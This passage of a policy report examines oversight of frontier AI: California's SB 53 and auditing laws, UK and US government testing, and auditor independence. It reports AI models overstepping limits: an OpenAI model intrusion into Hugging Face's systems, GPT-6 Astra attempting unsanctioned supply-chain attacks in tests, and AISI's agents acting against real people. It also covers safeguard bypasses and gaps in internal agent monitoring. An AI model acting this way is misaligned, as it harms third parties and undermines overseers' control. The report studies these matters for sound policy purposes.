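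Some of these exclusions are legitimate because California has separate laws on companion chatbots, privacy, fraud and workers, which a law about catastrophes doesn't need to repeat. But Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers also weakened the bill after technology companies lobbied them, giving up provisions on safety and liability. The Legislature also started from the frameworks that developers had already published, which may be why the law's three routes to catastrophe resemble the risks those companies had chosen.

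### What the state can check

State officials can easily tell whether a developer has published its documents on time. They can also sue it for breaking its own framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But this gives the developer a reason to promise less. A company that commits to four specific tests and runs only three has broken the law, but it probably wouldn't have if it had committed only to "appropriate testing".

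The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer can still keep quiet, like the seller in Grossman's model. But California's officials, unlike Grossman's buyers, may not know which tests the developer has run. SB 53 does not let them enter a laboratory, test a model, order an outside evaluation or stop a release.

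Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than half an hour. The EU's maximum fine for a company of that size would be several hundred times as large. Penalties for repeated violations could add up, and the publicity of a lawsuit might hurt more than the penalty, but the amount alone gives a company little reason to disclose a risk that would delay an important product.

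Employees may be the state's best source on what a developer leaves out. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of this law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

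These whistleblower protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this limit to late amendments. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations. But Bommasani and colleagues had suggested broader protection because a company can do something dangerous without breaking any law. Under a similar rule, an ordinary Boeing engineer who knew about the slow test pilot might not have been in the protected group.

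### The first year

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state held that the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems didn't meet the reporting threshold.

The law's wording makes this position understandable. An incident counts if someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and this causes death or injury, if a loss of control does so, or if a catastrophic risk materializes. No one has reported that the Hugging Face intrusion injured anybody or caused anything close to $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk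 of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception. A prosecutor might have argued that a breakout from a secure environment qualified, but OpenAI could have disputed whether it met several of these conditions.

The report that inspired the law had praised reporting systems in other fields for collecting near misses as well as injuries, but SB 53 mostly requires reports after an injury has occurred. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed bill, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original. The vetoed bill's shutdown requirement might not have prevented the intrusion, though, since a developer can shut down a model only after noticing a problem.

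There is little official evidence on the law's other effects, because the first yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027. In November, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting such laws into practice. It defends SB 53 as a critical first step and identifies three areas where California needs to do more: building up independent evaluation, making sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research.

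The Carnegie guide says the approach lets government bodies verify companies' claims. That is the aim, but SB 53 gives those bodies documents to read and few means of testing the claims. The guide also treats some basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. From 2027, the state's technology department must review each year who counts as a frontier developer, but not what counts as a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident. The Hugging Face case exposed a weakness in a definition that this review doesn't cover.

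The state may also have difficulty finding people to do the verifying, because it is recruiting from the same small group of experts as the companies it oversees. Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report and helped write the Carnegie guide, has since joined Anthropic. One of the guide's advisers now works at OpenAI, and another of its writers works at the Office of Emergency Services. All three finished their work on the guide before they moved, so this is no reason to dismiss their conclusions.

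New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. When Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025, legislators in New York and Illinois were considering bills that also included yearly third-party audits, which SB 53 lacks. Similar requirements save companies work and give their reports more readers. They do less to reduce regulators' dependence on developers, because three governments reading the same company's account don't have three independent estimates of the risk.

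### From checking companies to setting standards

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws meant to create a profession of AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state accredit independent verification organisations, which assess the safety of AI models. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors with rules on their independence. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that from 2029 only registered auditors will be allowed to do the audits the law covers. Moses notes that neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

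SB 813 instead offers developers a possible advantage in court. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the developer's liability. A developer that expects a good result may therefore pay for an audit, and one with something to hide can decline. Declining wouldn't prove much, because the developer could plausibly blame the cost or a shortage of accredited auditors. The state doesn't have to publish its accreditation criteria until May 2027.

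Nine days later Newsom issued his executive order. It cites apparent attempts to use AI to create biological weapons, as well as AI agents that hacked other companies, in some instances undetected for months. It tells officials to finish preparing the auditor register by December 2027, and it asked them for advice on four possible changes:

- placing independent verifiers inside developers' laboratories;
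- requiring independent verification of frameworks, release reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which verifiers would check regularly;
- widening the definition of critical safety incidents to include more losses of control.

*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) points out that this revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

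The answer, published on 18 November, went further than the questions. The order's second proposal would have let the independent verifiers decide whether the standards were adequate. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) instead recommends that "the state, not companies themselves" set baseline standards for all AI companies. It also recommends independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

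| Question | SB 53 | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks count? | Lawmakers define catastrophic risk, and developers choose the scenarios within it | The state adds self-improvement as a danger it may limit |
| By what method? | The developer's own | Baseline standards from the state, with independent testing |
| Who holds the data? | The developer, which sends summaries and reports a few kinds of incident | Independent testers see more, and developers report more incidents |
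| Is the risk acceptable? | The developer decides | The state can order a shutdown or a cap |

If the Legislature adopted these recommendations, developers would still know the most about their models, but the state would no longer depend on them for the standards or the final decision. The state would need many more experts of its own, unless it left most of the technical work to the verifiers.

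### Was disclosure the right place to start?

The American Enterprise Institute argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac supports this argument, because their regulator never updated it. A state standard for AI could become outdated much sooner, and a company that met an obsolete standard might look safer than it was.

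The weaknesses of the first year don't refute that case. SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face intrusion because of how it defined an incident, and lawmakers could widen that definition without prescribing how anyone builds a model. But better disclosure wouldn't change who decides whether a risk is acceptable or reveal a danger that the developer never assessed. Baseline standards could address part of this problem while still letting developers make their own assessments, much as the output floor still lets banks use their own models. How well the standards worked would depend on how often the state updated them.

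Companies' views of the newer laws are mixed. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed SB 813 and AB 1405 because they would create a California system while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. Its support commits it to little while audits remain voluntary, so its response to compulsory audits will be better evidence of its position.

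The US Constitution may also affect how much of a company's risk model a state can obtain. Bommasani and colleagues explain that courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial" than one that is "highly subjective". An estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is more subjective than a test score. California may therefore find it easier to compel companies to disclose test results than the reasoning they use to judge danger from those results. The state could avoid much of this problem by writing its own risk model, because it would then need only facts from the company.

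None of the November recommendations is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A California law passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of legislators voted to bring it in sooner. Moses expects the federal government to resist any binding safety requirement, since the Justice Department already has a task force that targets state AI laws, including California's.

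## Government institutes and outside evaluators that test models themselves

California's administration now recommends independent testing before release, which already happens in Britain. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, runs its own tests on frontier models, so it doesn't have to accept a developer's scores. The Federal Reserve also runs its own tests on banks, but it can demand their data and act on the results. AISI needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model and has no power over what the developer does next.

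### How the British institute works

The government set up the institute in 2023 to give officials a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. In its first two years, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems. It gets early access to models through voluntary arrangements. On its blog, AISI describes collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind and, since May 2026, a partnership with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

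AISI chooses which risks to study and uses its own methods. Like the developers, it tests whether models can help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. It has also studied political persuasion, fraud, sycophancy and effects on workers' productivity, most of which are missing from the developers' safety frameworks. The developer still controls access to the model and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

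### The hacking test of December 2026

Much of AISI's work on hacking uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must break into without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network in which AISI had deliberately left a route for attackers. AISI then built harder ranges, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for the hardest so far.

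Zero Energy is a cyber range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI designed it with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency. AISI also had experts review its security and did not deliberately leave a way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the range took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI had expected it to stay difficult for some time. However, two models solved it the first time AISI used it.

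| OpenAI model | Completed runs in which it solved the range | Median cost of a solution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve runs are enough for a fairly firm conclusion, because a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12. AISI also reported that both Astra models did "original and experimental security research", forming hypotheses and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

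Several conditions made the task easier for the models. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, and nobody was watching the network and responding to intrusions. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so although they had no passwords, they effectively started as an attacker who was already inside. The lack of internet access made the task harder. The network was also smaller than most companies', which left fewer ways in but less to search. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and its next version will test an attacker who starts outside the network separately from one who starts inside.

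Whether it was right to turn the safeguards off depends on what a regulator wants to know. The result without safeguards is relevant if thieves steal the model or if OpenAI's own staff use a version with fewer restrictions. When members of the public use the model, the safeguards matter a great deal, and the available figures on them come from OpenAI. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further safeguards that might catch the attacker, so this calculation is only a reason for regulators to ask for more than a single refusal rate.

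AISI says its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. Its evidence covers only the part of OpenAI's definition about planning and carrying out new attacks, because tests on a simulated network can't show whether a model could break into many real critical systems.

This agreement is good evidence that OpenAI did not exaggerate, but it is little evidence of whether AISI would catch a company that understated a danger. "Critical" is OpenAI's highest level, so AISI could not have found the rating too low. AISI also published its results two weeks after OpenAI's document on GPT-6.2 Astra and almost three months after the release of GPT-6 Astra.

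Irregular, another outside tester, also found a large improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware, in which the success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on "Easy" challenges and from 17% to 39% on "Hard" ones. But neither model solved an "Elite" challenge. The difficulty labels are evidently rough, since the older model did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. Irregular's results don't contradict the Critical rating, but a regulator that had seen only AISI's perfect scores might have thought the model could succeed against any target.

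### Where outside findings and developers' claims differ

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it said that the model excelled at "exercising care, respecting task boundaries, and communicating transparently". Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* contrasts this claim with independent tests in which the model exceeded the limits of its task. On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's previous models had. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on.

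Both accounts could be accurate, because a model may follow its instructions more reliably in ordinary work and still overstep them more often when that would help it finish a difficult task. But a regulator that relied on OpenAI's description would have judged the model's behaviour too favourably. AISI's finding appeared 25 days after the release, and AISI had no authority to make OpenAI respond to it. The disagreement also concerned the model's general behaviour, not a threshold in OpenAI's framework, so OpenAI did not have to revise any formal rating.

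Government testers can have the same accidents as developers. During a routine test of hacking ability in 2026, AISI's AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and later examined why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack. In October it described improvements to its security and said that more work remained. AISI deserves credit for its openness, but an agency that investigates its own failure has a conflict of interest, just as a developer does. A government that tests dangerous models will therefore need someone outside the testing team to check how it contains them.

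### The American institute and the White House review

In late 2024, AISI and the US AI Safety Institute tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The US institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, CAISI says it has completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models. Its testers can use unreleased models, and its agreements with developers cover classified and unclassified work. The number of evaluations is weak evidence of influence because it doesn't measure how often a result changed a developer's plans.

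In 2026 the White House added a review of its own. On 2 June President Trump signed an order that lets developers open their strongest models to officials up to 30 days before launch (*White House to host meeting on new AI review regime*, ChinaTechNews, 2026). Concern about Anthropic's Mythos prompted the order. Anthropic had at first declined to release the model because it could find weaknesses in computer systems. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (*Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, Tech Times, 2026). Later that month, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models, while the White House was still urging Meta to join.

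The government did have other ways to stop a model. In the same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a reported method of bypassing their safeguards. Anthropic had to take both models offline for more than two weeks. The threat of such orders may persuade companies to cooperate with a voluntary review, but it may also make them reluctant to show the government anything alarming. Coglianese and Lazer make a similar argument about a firm that avoids a study because the regulator could act on it.

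The government finished the framework for its review by the 1 August deadline but kept it secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wanted it published, and notes that the big companies had read it while open-source developers were largely left out.

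The White House showed its framework only to the companies whose models it would review. Those companies can prepare for the test, and independent researchers can't look for what it omits. Secrecy can be defended on the grounds that a published test is easier to prepare for and that parts of this one may rest on national security intelligence. But the Federal Reserve kept its models secret from the banks it tested, whereas the White House shared its framework with the companies under review.

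At the end of September the administration settled on self-regulation. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (SpaceX in later reports) signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which centres on internal controls and independent audits. It had no dates at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that the companies accepted in December:

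| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. The Chinese technology site IT Home (2026) adds that nobody has yet fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor. A company could therefore hire an auditor before the scope of the audit is settled, and the auditor would probably have to let the company set it.

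### What governments and developers each know

Governments often know more than developers about who might misuse a model. Intelligence services follow hostile states, terrorists and criminals, and they hold secrets about weapons that companies can't legally see. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, cites the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, describing rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. In one documented case, the National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, contributed this kind of knowledge to a test by helping with Zero Energy.

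The number of people who would try to misuse a model can matter as much as the quality of its safeguards. Suppose a developer's safeguards stop 99% of serious attempts to get help with a weapon. If ten groups each try once in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If 200 groups try, it is about 87%. Calculating the risk therefore requires both the developer, which is better placed to measure how often the safeguards work, and the intelligence services, which are better placed to estimate how many groups would try.

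Sharing secret estimates creates a new problem, because developers and the public usually can't check them. A government that wanted to restrict a model for political reasons could cite intelligence that nobody else is allowed to read. Officials could reduce this danger by letting a few cleared experts from outside the agency examine the evidence.

Developers know far more than governments about how they train a model and what they use it for inside the company. OpenAI, for example, says it monitors its models' complete activity, including their written reasoning, and runs an evaluation that can block a model from internal use. An outsider who could only query the finished model could not confirm either. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its own AI agents. AISI has also tested frontier companies' internal monitors, so governments can rely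 less on developers' own accounts when developers give outsiders access.

Neither developers nor governments are well placed to assess slow social harms such as emotional dependence. Developers have records of conversations but seldom know what happens to a user over several years. Governments have statistics on health and employment but usually can't tell who was using which chatbot. AISI's research on persuasion and sycophancy helps by measuring how a model influences people, but a short experiment can't show how years of daily use would affect a teenager's friendships. That would require studies that followed the same people over a long period, with their consent, and combined both kinds of data. Because such studies would take much longer than 30 days, their results could inform rules for later models but not the decision to release a new one.

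### What limits outside testers

Developers may influence even testers that take none of their money, because they can withdraw voluntary access. AISI is publicly funded, but it needs companies to keep sharing their next models, so it has a reason not to embarrass them. Its published criticism of GPT-6 Astra is some evidence that it resists this pressure. AISI doesn't need permission to test open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In July it found that two recent ones matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. But a developer can no longer recall a model once its weights are public.

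An agency with 30 days of access to a model can mostly run only tests it already has, since a new test like Zero Energy took five months to build. It therefore has to guess which dangers will matter months before it sees the model. Too little computing power can also make a model look safer than it is. AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing power changes how capable an AI agent appears, and it noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different instructions. A developer that gives outside testers little time and computing power could truthfully report that they found no danger.

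Outside testers also depend on developers to run their tests. Only the developer can supply a version with the safeguards off, and the tester needs a way to confirm that it is otherwise the version the company will release or use. AISI has built and published its own testing tools, which has reduced its reliance on company software. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can still substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information, generally under contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They also point out that outsiders often can't tell whether someone has softened or withheld a negative finding.

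Staff also move between testers and developers, as they have in California. AISI hired leaders from DeepMind in its first months. These moves bring the government knowledge it couldn't easily get otherwise, but they also mean an official may be assessing a former colleague's work or a future employer's model.

Private auditors have the same conflict of interest as the platforms' auditors in the EU, because the company they examine usually pays them. Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. A harsh report that raised the chance of losing the contract by 20 percentage points would cost the auditor $1 million on average. The auditor could avoid this loss without falsifying anything, by agreeing to a narrower scope or accepting the company's explanation a little too readily.

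### Proposals for stronger checks

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that private auditors get secure access to confidential information and examine a whole company, including its internal use of models, its security and how it makes safety decisions. The proposal covers misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Most developers' frameworks cover a narrower range of risks. Under this proposal, auditors would at least have to ask about a risk that threatens a company's income.

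Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They want the most advanced developers to reach the next level soon, where auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Even a good audit today therefore leaves a regulator partly dependent on the developer's honesty.

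To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues would require financial disclosures from auditors, standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between auditing and the industry in either direction. The waiting periods would reduce conflicts of interest but make it harder to find staff in a field that already has too few experts. They also want governments to back a body that would oversee auditors and could revoke their accreditation. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors but don't settle on one. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI models and might benefit from greater demand for audits, though they also have direct experience of how companies restrict access.

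Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the government to assign auditors to developers. An auditor would then have less reason to please the company, since the company couldn't reward it with another contract. Assignment would work best if the auditor's fee didn't depend on the company's goodwill either, for instance because every developer paid into a common fund. Assignment wouldn't give auditors access or skill they lacked, and an administration could assign friendly auditors to companies it favoured. Publishing the rules for assignment, or drawing auditors at random from a qualified list, would make favouritism harder.

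Microsoft, which did not sign the White House commitment, has called for mandatory government testing. Its support is notable because it builds models itself, although a rule that applied to all its competitors would disadvantage it less than testing alone would. A legal duty would prevent developers from withdrawing access when they expected a bad result, and it would cover companies that hadn't volunteered. But many of the present weaknesses would remain if the law let the company choose the version, the computing budget and the date of the test. The government would also need enough testers to avoid delaying safe models.

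A mandatory test also has to have some consequence. In its report of 18 November, the Commons committee warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when public and company safety assessments differ. If OpenAI had rated a model "High" and AISI thought it was "Critical", AISI could have told the company and ministers or published its evidence, but the company could still have released the model. The ten gaps the committee identifies in Britain's framework include the lack of legal powers to get access to models, verify safety claims independently and halt deployment. It concludes that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide what risks society should accept.

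A power to halt a release would still need a rule for cases where the developer and the institute disagree. Suppose each would miss a real danger 20% of the time and raise a false alarm about a safe model 10% of the time. If either could stop a release and their errors were independent, together they would miss 4% of dangers but delay 19% of safe models. If the institute relied on the developer's tools and data, the two would tend to make the same mistakes, and the institute would catch fewer of the dangers the developer missed.

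The rule must also settle whether the company may release the model while it and the government dispute the model's safety. If the company may release the model until the government proves it dangerous, it gains by giving testers little time. If the company must wait until the dispute ends, it has a reason to provide good access early, but a cautious agency could hold back a useful product for months. A short automatic delay with a deadline for a decision would be a reasonable compromise, provided the agency could extend it if the company had obstructed the test. Britain could enforce such a delay only on domestic sales, and the committee acknowledges that firms in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models.
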